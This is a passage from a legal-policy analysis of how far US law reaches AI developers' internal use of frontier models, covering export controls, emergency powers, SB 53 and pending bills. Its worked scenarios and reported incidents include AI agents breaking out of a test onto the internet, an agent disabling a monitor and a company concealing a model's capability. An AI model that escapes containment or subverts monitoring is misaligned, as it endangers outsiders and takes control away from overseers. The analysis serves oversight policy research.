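A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. No ruling on that question appears to be public, and a judge may now find the case moot because Commerce has withdrawn the controls. The legal basis for restricting remote access is therefore arguable, but the argument against it is stronger.

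Weights, by contrast, are the technology itself, and according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay, a control on them would fit the regulations much more easily. It would not affect ordinary customers, who never see the weights, but it would affect foreign engineers who work with them. Foreign employees who only query the model through an internal program are in much the same legal position as customers.

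### Control over release and control over use

The June order restricted internal use, but only by foreign employees and, for Mythos 5, only for two weeks. An American engineer at Anthropic could lawfully have kept using both models throughout, including to train their successors. The order would have hindered automated research even less, because AI agents have no nationality and could keep running after every foreign researcher was removed from a project.

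The government learned of the problem because Anthropic had released Fable and a business partner tested it. If Anthropic had kept the model inside the company, Amazon's researchers could not have examined it, and Jassy would have had nothing to report.

The administration held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for nearly two weeks and approved its general release on July 8. That same day, agents reached the internet from the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face attack. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The government had been deciding who could buy access, which did not affect how OpenAI isolated its own tests.

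The episode does show that the government can act quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter, whereas California took four months to sue OpenAI. The episode also shows that a doubtful legal power can produce concessions. Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models could give officials some knowledge of its unreleased systems, but that knowledge depends on the terms of an unpublished agreement with one company.

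### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who declares a national emergency to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Presidents use the Act mainly for sanctions, and it was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that LawAI counted.

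The government has already used the Act to seek information about AI development. In his 2023 order, Biden relied on it to have Commerce make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. The rule covered foreigners renting American computers, so it would have revealed nothing about an American developer using its own.

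The president could also require foreign customers or suppliers to meet safety conditions before dealing with American developers. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would include a model's weights or answers in that category. Work by American staff on American computers involves no foreign transaction. The government might argue that foreign shareholders bring such work under the Act, which covers property in which a foreigner has any interest, but using a minority shareholding to control a company's research would greatly expand the Act's use.

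Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older emergency statute, lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. It mentions neither foreigners nor transactions. Congress was thinking of radio stations that might guide enemy bombers, but read literally, the statute might cover many of the computers in a data centre. According to LawAI, no president has ever used the power, and one is unlikely to use it to oversee AI.

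### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can require more of companies that want federal contracts. Under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, the president can set government-wide contracting policy as long as the policy has a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold a requirement that AI contractors follow safety practices, including when they develop new models. That may be somewhat optimistic, because several appeals courts read the same statute narrowly when they blocked a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' employees.

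A government contract can cover matters that no general law covers, such as how a company monitors AI agents it uses only internally, and can give officials a right to inspect. If a contractor knowingly makes a false and important statement about its compliance to get paid, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss. An employee who knows the statement is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

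But a company can decline the contract, and a developer with enough private customers may be willing to. The government may also want something other than safety, and its buying power can make a developer loosen its safeguards as well as tighten them. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the government refused the restrictions Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

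### The voluntary framework and the accord

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 tells national security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify for government review. The order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the order invokes no statute, so it could not lawfully have created such a requirement.

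The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Several commentators think it is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, agrees. Their view is reasonable, because a company that refuses a request now knows that an export order may follow. Despite this pressure, a developer that ignored the framework would not be breaking any law.

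The framework is also timed around product launches. Officials get access to a model some weeks before its release, when the company's staff may already have used it for months. The framework might not cover a model that the company never intends to release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to internal use. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

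An auditor who examines internal controls could discover that a company's agents often run without monitoring. But no statute punishes a company that misses the deadline or gives officials a right to the auditor's findings. The accord could still have indirect legal effects, since the FTC may have a deception case against a company that falsely tells customers it is keeping its commitments.

Existing law could also make some agreements between companies easier. If the leading developers agreed to slow down, they might violate antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved for national defence, though it cannot compel a company to join. LawAI mentions an agreed pace for larger training runs as one possible use. The section is permanent, and CBS News' *Trump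 invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that Trump invoked it in 2026 to bring munitions makers together.

### How far an old statute can stretch

If an agency tried to regulate internal AI research under one of these statutes, a developer could challenge the agency in court on several grounds.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the EPA from using an old clean-air provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. A permanent licensing system for frontier AI would probably count as a major question, but a letter to one company about one model might not.

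It is less certain how strongly the major questions doctrine applies in national security cases. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, even though it allows the president to "regulate" imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Under either approach, it would be hard to read a statute about foreign transactions as granting power over domestic research.

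*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' duty to defer to agencies, but it helps developers less than they might expect. Judges must still respect Congress's choice to give an official discretion in plain terms, as the Defense Production Act does when it lets the president do what he "deems necessary or appropriate". *Loper Bright* also rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress exempted most export control decisions from that statute. A company that challenges an export order usually has to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that another reading of the law is better.

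The First Amendment protects scientific research most strongly when the researcher wants to publish it. In the 1990s, judges struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. Courts have rarely allowed the government to block publication in advance. A federal judge allowed this in 1979, when a magazine planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

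*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) observes that it remains unclear whether weights are speech. LawAI thinks the government has a stronger case for restricting weights than for restricting other code, because people cannot read weights and they only tell a computer what to do. The issue is milder for internal use, because an order to stop running an experiment mainly restricts conduct, although an order forbidding researchers to discuss the results would restrict speech. If a statute allowed the government to limit secret research, it could therefore defend those limits more easily than limits on published research.

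### The 2024 memo and the events of 2026

In 2024, LawAI concluded that existing powers could not provide a complete oversight system, but it considered five particularly promising: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, funding conditions and the FTC's consumer protection powers. It correctly expected new uses of export controls in the near future, although few people would have predicted a ban on all foreign access to a single company's models.

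In 2026 the government showed that it can delay or withdraw a commercial model, whether or not a court would eventually approve. That amounts to a rough licensing power over what the memo calls proliferation, the spread of models to other people. The government has not shown a similar power over the creation of models, and its tracking of creation has weakened because the reports under Biden's order have ended and no compulsory federal substitute exists. The memo's answer is still "no", most clearly for internal use.

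### Scenarios 3 and 5

In scenario 3, agents do three months of research at a private company whose staff are all US citizens. The next table shows what the federal government could do about it under each power.

| Power | Learn of the research | Set conditions | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC industry studies, section 6(b) | Clear, once the FTC issues an order | None | None |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Arguable | None | None |
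| Defense Production Act, allocation | None | Arguable | Arguable |
| Export controls | None | None | None |
| Emergency economic powers | None | None | None |
| Federal contracts | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None, because the company can give up the contract |

All the favourable answers depend on an official choosing to act, and nothing in the scenario would prompt an official to do so. Action could also come too late. The government first demanded information about three months after Biden issued his order, which is as long as the whole research programme in scenario 3.

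If some of the researchers were foreign nationals, Commerce could send the company a letter requiring licences for their access to the weights. Commerce's authority to do so would be arguable, though stronger than it was in June. The company would not need those licences until the letter arrived, because the general control on weights is not in effect. The company could then move the foreign researchers to other work and continue without them.

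In scenario 5, the federal powers apply mainly to the thieves. If they were foreign and the government could identify them, the president could freeze their American assets under an emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. Sending the weights to a Chinese military intelligence service would probably also violate the export regulations. Neither the freeze nor the export regulations would recover the stolen copy. These statutes would not require the developer to guard the weights or to tell anyone about the theft.

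A defence contract could require an AI company to report the theft of its model weights. Standard Pentagon terms require a contractor to report a cyberattack within 72 hours of discovering it if the attack affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. The Pentagon should therefore hear of the theft in that time if the company kept the weights on such a system, but the company might not have to report it if the weights were on a separate commercial system.

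## A full worked test: self-improvement with no incident

Quiet self-improvement, scenario 3, is the hardest case for the claim that existing law covers internal AI, because nothing goes wrong in it. A full test needs more facts than the short version gave, so suppose that the same imaginary company continues the research for nine months, with this record:

- It earned $6 billion in 2025 from older models, 12 times California's revenue threshold, and spent $15 billion on AI development.
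- It began on March 1, 2026 and finished three generations of its best model, on June 29, September 27 and November 26. They took 120, 90 and 60 days.
- About 20,000 agents designed, ran and interpreted 85% of the experiments. The company's 400 human researchers chose the goals and read summaries.
- It published a safety framework and followed it. It assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use once for each model and judged the risk acceptable.
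- Containment and monitoring worked. No outsider suffered any harm, and the company said nothing publicly about the research.

As before, the company is private and everyone with access to the models is a US citizen. It has no federal contracts.

### Five answers

| Question | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law forbid the conduct? | None | Fast, well-contained research breaks no rule |
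| Does it require precautions beforehand? | Clear | SB 53 obliges the company to publish and follow a framework that covers internal use |
| Does it inform an authority? | Arguable | California receives summaries of internal risk, but they may not reveal the self-improvement |
| Does it let an authority stop the conduct in time? | Arguable | The president might reallocate scarce computing power under the Defense Production Act |
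| Does it make the company pay for harm? | None | Nobody has suffered a loss |

The "clear" grade for precautions means only that the company must follow a plan it wrote itself. The grade for informing an authority depends on what the company puts in its summaries. It could report that it had assessed the risk of losing control of its agents and found it low. An official could read that without learning that agents did 85% of the work, or that each model took less time than the one before.

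Enforcement is weaker than the grades suggest. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries but cannot order the company to do anything. The president might be able to slow the research, but SB 53 does not require anyone to share the summaries with the White House. California's attorney general could sue if the company violated its framework, but would probably need an employee to report the violation.

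The grade for stopping the research may also change within days. The Defense Production Act expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it again, and if it expires, the grade would fall to "none".

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the next table changes one fact and leaves the rest of the record alone.

| Changed fact | Forbid | Precautions | Inform | Stop | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
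| No change | None | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| A foreign researcher has access to the weights | None, or arguable once Commerce requires a licence | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| The company's shares trade publicly | None | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| The company said publicly that humans review every step | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| An agent disables a monitor | Arguable | Clear | Arguable | Arguable | None |
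| Agents escape and injure a hospital patient | Arguable | Clear | Clear | Arguable | Arguable |

The foreign researcher makes little difference, because the company could respond to a licence requirement by moving that person to another project.

Being listed on a stock market would not change any of the grades, although it could matter in practice. The company would have to describe its material risks in regular reports, and investors might learn more from those than California does from the confidential summaries. It would still be debatable whether the pace of the research is itself material.

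Whether the company broke the law depends most on the false statement. Staff do not read most of the code, so a claim that humans review every step is untrue. If the company made the claim to reassure customers, California's Unfair Competition Law clearly forbids it. An engineer who reported the false claim to an agency would also have protection that she would lack if the research were merely dangerous. But a court would order the company to correct the statement, and the company could do that by deleting one sentence, then continue the research.

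If an agent disables a monitor, the company may have departed from its framework, depending on what it promised there. If the event also counted as a critical safety incident, the company would have to report it to California within 15 days instead of by the end of the quarter.

Adding an injured patient to the scenario changes three answers, more than changing any other fact does. A loss of control that causes bodily injury is clearly a reportable incident, and the patient has an arguable negligence claim. Adding the injury means changing other facts too, because the agents need a way to reach the hospital. If they had caused the hospital only financial loss, the duty to report would remain doubtful, as it is for the break-out in scenario 1.

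None of the changes makes it clear that anyone would have the power to stop the research. Even the injured patient would most likely get only an order to improve containment, and the rest of the programme would continue.

### How long the law takes

The company's latest generation took 60 days. This table compares that with how long various duties and powers take to operate, using real cases where there are any.

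| Duty or power | Days | Number of 60-day generations | Does it reach this research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter, from receipt to Anthropic's withdrawal of its models | Less than 1 | Almost none | No, because all the staff are US citizens |
| Incident report under SB 53 | 15 | 0.25 | No, because there is no incident |
| Order to report under the Defense Production Act, from Biden's order to the first demands | About 90 | 1.5 | Arguably |
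| Summary of internal risk under SB 53 | Up to 92 | 1.5 | Yes |
| State lawsuit, from OpenAI's admission to California's complaint | 118 | 2 | Only on a very weak nuisance theory |
| Preliminary injunction, from Amazon's suit to the order against Perplexity | About 120 | 2 | Only on the same theory |
| Appeal, from that order to the Ninth Circuit's reversal | 148 | 2.5 | Only on the same theory |
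| Yearly audit in Illinois | 365 | 6 | Not before 2028 |

The two fastest legal tools do not apply to this research, and nearly everything that might apply takes longer than a generation.

Suppose the company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. California receives one on June 30, the day after the company finishes its first model, and another on September 30, three days after it finishes the second. The company finishes the third on November 26, 35 days before the next summary is due. If the state sued on June 30 and obtained an injunction as quickly as Amazon did, the order would arrive on October 28. By then the company would have finished the second model and be halfway through the third.

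This comparison is somewhat unfair to the courts, which can act within days on strong evidence. An authority also might need to act only before a particular dangerous step, not within one generation. But quarterly reporting works less well as research speeds up, even if the company meets every deadline. A summary covers less than one generation in spring but could cover one and a half by winter.

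Legislators could slow the research instead of speeding up the law. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also describes, would lengthen this company's latest interval from 60 days to between 120 and 150. A quarterly summary would then arrive at least once in every generation.

### The full grid

The next table applies the five questions to all five scenarios. The grades are for the company's conduct, not any thief's. For concealed capability, the table uses version A, in which the company says nothing. An asterisk marks a grade that competent lawyers might dispute.

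| Scenario | Forbid | Precautions | Inform | Stop in time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break-out | Arguable | Clear* | Arguable* | None* | Arguable |
| 2. Disabled monitoring | Arguable | Clear* | Arguable | None | None |
| 3. Quiet self-improvement | None* | Clear* | Arguable* | Arguable* | None |
| 4. Concealed capability | None | Clear* | Arguable | Arguable* | None |
| 5. Stolen model | None | Clear* | None | None | Arguable, if someone uses the copy to cause harm |

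In version B of scenario 4, the company falsely says its testing has found the model safe. If that statement reassured customers, the answer to whether the law forbids the company's conduct becomes "clear".

Of the 25 answers, five are clear, ten are arguable and ten are none. All five clear answers are about precautions and depend on SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year. The four arguable answers on informing an authority also depend on it. Without SB 53, the grid would have no clear answers, six arguable ones and 19 nones. Older, more general laws therefore provide very little of the protection that applies before anyone is hurt.

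Those laws do better when there is a victim. The break-out scenario has the most arguable answers, and claims for compensation arise only in the break-out and theft scenarios. The totals describe these five scenarios, not internal AI in general. If three of the five involved injured outsiders, the column on payment would look much stronger.

An authority has an arguable power to stop the company's conduct only in scenarios 3 and 4, where it continues for months. The break-out, the nine hours without monitoring and the theft are all over before any official hears of them. But scenarios 3 and 4 are also the ones with no visible event that would lead an official to act.

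### Where lawyers would disagree

Lawyers can dispute any arguable answer in court. The asterisks mark a different kind of disagreement, about which grade is right.

- Precautions, all scenarios. A lawyer who thinks SB 53 must require adequate precautions, and not just a published plan, would grade the whole column "arguable". This disagreement affects the grid most, because it would remove every clear answer.
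- Scenario 1, inform. The break-out injured nobody, so the case for a duty to report is weak. A strict grader would call it "none".
- Scenario 1, stop. A court might order the company not to repeat the test. A lawyer who counts that as stopping the conduct in time would say "arguable".
- Scenario 3, forbid. California could argue that the research is a public nuisance and cite old cases about gunpowder. The company would reply that those cases concerned careless storage, whereas its containment worked. The reply is persuasive enough to justify "none", but some state lawyers would disagree.
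- Scenario 3, inform. The company assessed its internal risk, so it clearly owes California a summary. Someone who asks only whether a report is due would grade this "clear". The lower grade reflects doubt about whether the report would reveal the self-improvement.
- Scenarios 3 and 4, stop. The president would have to find that computing power is scarce and essential to national defence. Many lawyers would regard that as a pretext for restricting research and answer "none".

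Four of the five grades for self-improvement with no incident are therefore open to dispute, even though its facts are the simplest. Lawyers can argue from past court decisions about intrusions and thefts, but there are almost none about research that has hurt nobody.

### What the pending bills would change

The following table compares the main pending bills with the grid. Congress has passed none of them, so they do not affect any grade.

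| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main answer it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; one sponsor has revised it | Scenario 5, inform: none to clear |
| MONITOR Act | New in the Senate | Scenario 4, inform: arguable to clear, if the company seeks to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Scenario 3, stop: arguable to clear |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Scenario 2, inform: arguable to clear, if the company also sells the model |
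| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September; no sign of formal introduction | Scenario 3, forbid: none to clear, if the definition fits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September; no vote | Scenario 3, forbid: none to arguable |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill resembles SB 53 but drops several of its limits. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, so the company would have a much clearer duty to report scenarios 1 and 5. A developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all, not just whether to use it "extensively", as in SB 53. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

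The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026). Such a risk would be hard to show in scenario 3, where everything works. Lawmakers also still have to decide how to handle serious testing and training incidents that fall short of that threshold, according to *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the FRONTIER Act, wants to add rules on containment to it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

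The July version could also have weakened the grid for a time, because it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in areas such as incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the ban would take effect immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. Trahan has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

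*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That would do little about scenario 3, because the company releases nothing. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight". It would also make developers liable for unintended actions against outsiders, which would strengthen the New York firm's claim in scenario 1.

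Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. At its most recent pace, the company in the worked test could finish nine more models by then.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, seems designed for scenario 2. Its definition of an incident includes an AI system subverting a monitoring mechanism, whether or not it causes harm. The company would have 15 days to report the incident, and the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

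However, the bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would probably not cover a model that stays inside the company. The bill also excludes structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, even though its sponsors cite that attack as a reason for the bill.

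Two proposals would prohibit some research outright. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. The act would also place independent auditors in every frontier laboratory and make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards. In scenario 3, humans still choose the goals, so the company could argue that its models are not improving themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban that depends on what a system can do, not how the company built it. WLRN quotes a summary of the ban, which describes the covered systems as able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". The company might not know whether a model met that description until it had finished training it.

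The bill that most directly addresses California's lack of information, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is much more modest. It would let CAISI ask developers how much research their models complete without human review, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Participation would be voluntary. The bill's sponsor, Representative George Whitesides, said Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies were handing research to machines.

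Several other bills focus on release. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* describes a bill that would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, extendable once by another 30 days. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require the Department of Energy to test models before deployment. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care but override state AI laws. If the draft displaced SB 53, the effect on the grid would depend on whether the new duty covered internal use.

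Any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that much support. Limits on the research itself would probably be harder to pass.

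### A gap may be a choice

A defender of existing law can accept every "none" in the grid and reply that legislators left research free on purpose. Most research needs no licence, and a country that required one for every promising experiment would make fewer discoveries.

California's history supports this reply. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of that controversy. When California enacted SB 53 in 2025, it expressly addressed internal use and chose disclosure over limits on research.

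The evidence of a deliberate choice by Congress is weaker. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI because it fears they will discourage development. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Congress may also have passed nothing because it works slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee and none had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

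A gap in the law gets the same grade whether or not it is deliberate. If legislators chose to leave self-improvement unrestricted, existing law still does not forbid it, and the question becomes whether they chose well.

There are good reasons to be cautious about limits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, warn that slowing AI could delay large benefits, such as new cures for diseases. They are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues propose that any intervention should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should have only small downsides if the danger never appears. An immediate ban on self-improving models would have difficulty meeting the second condition.

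Requiring companies to tell the government about their research is much easier to justify on those terms, and the same article puts transparency first among its recommendations. OpenAI has asked for something similar. Zvi quotes the company's warning in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that self-improvement will create challenges "existing institutions are not equipped to address". OpenAI opposed giving CAISI the power to block a model, but wanted it to develop independent assessments that would let policymakers keep track of progress towards self-improvement.
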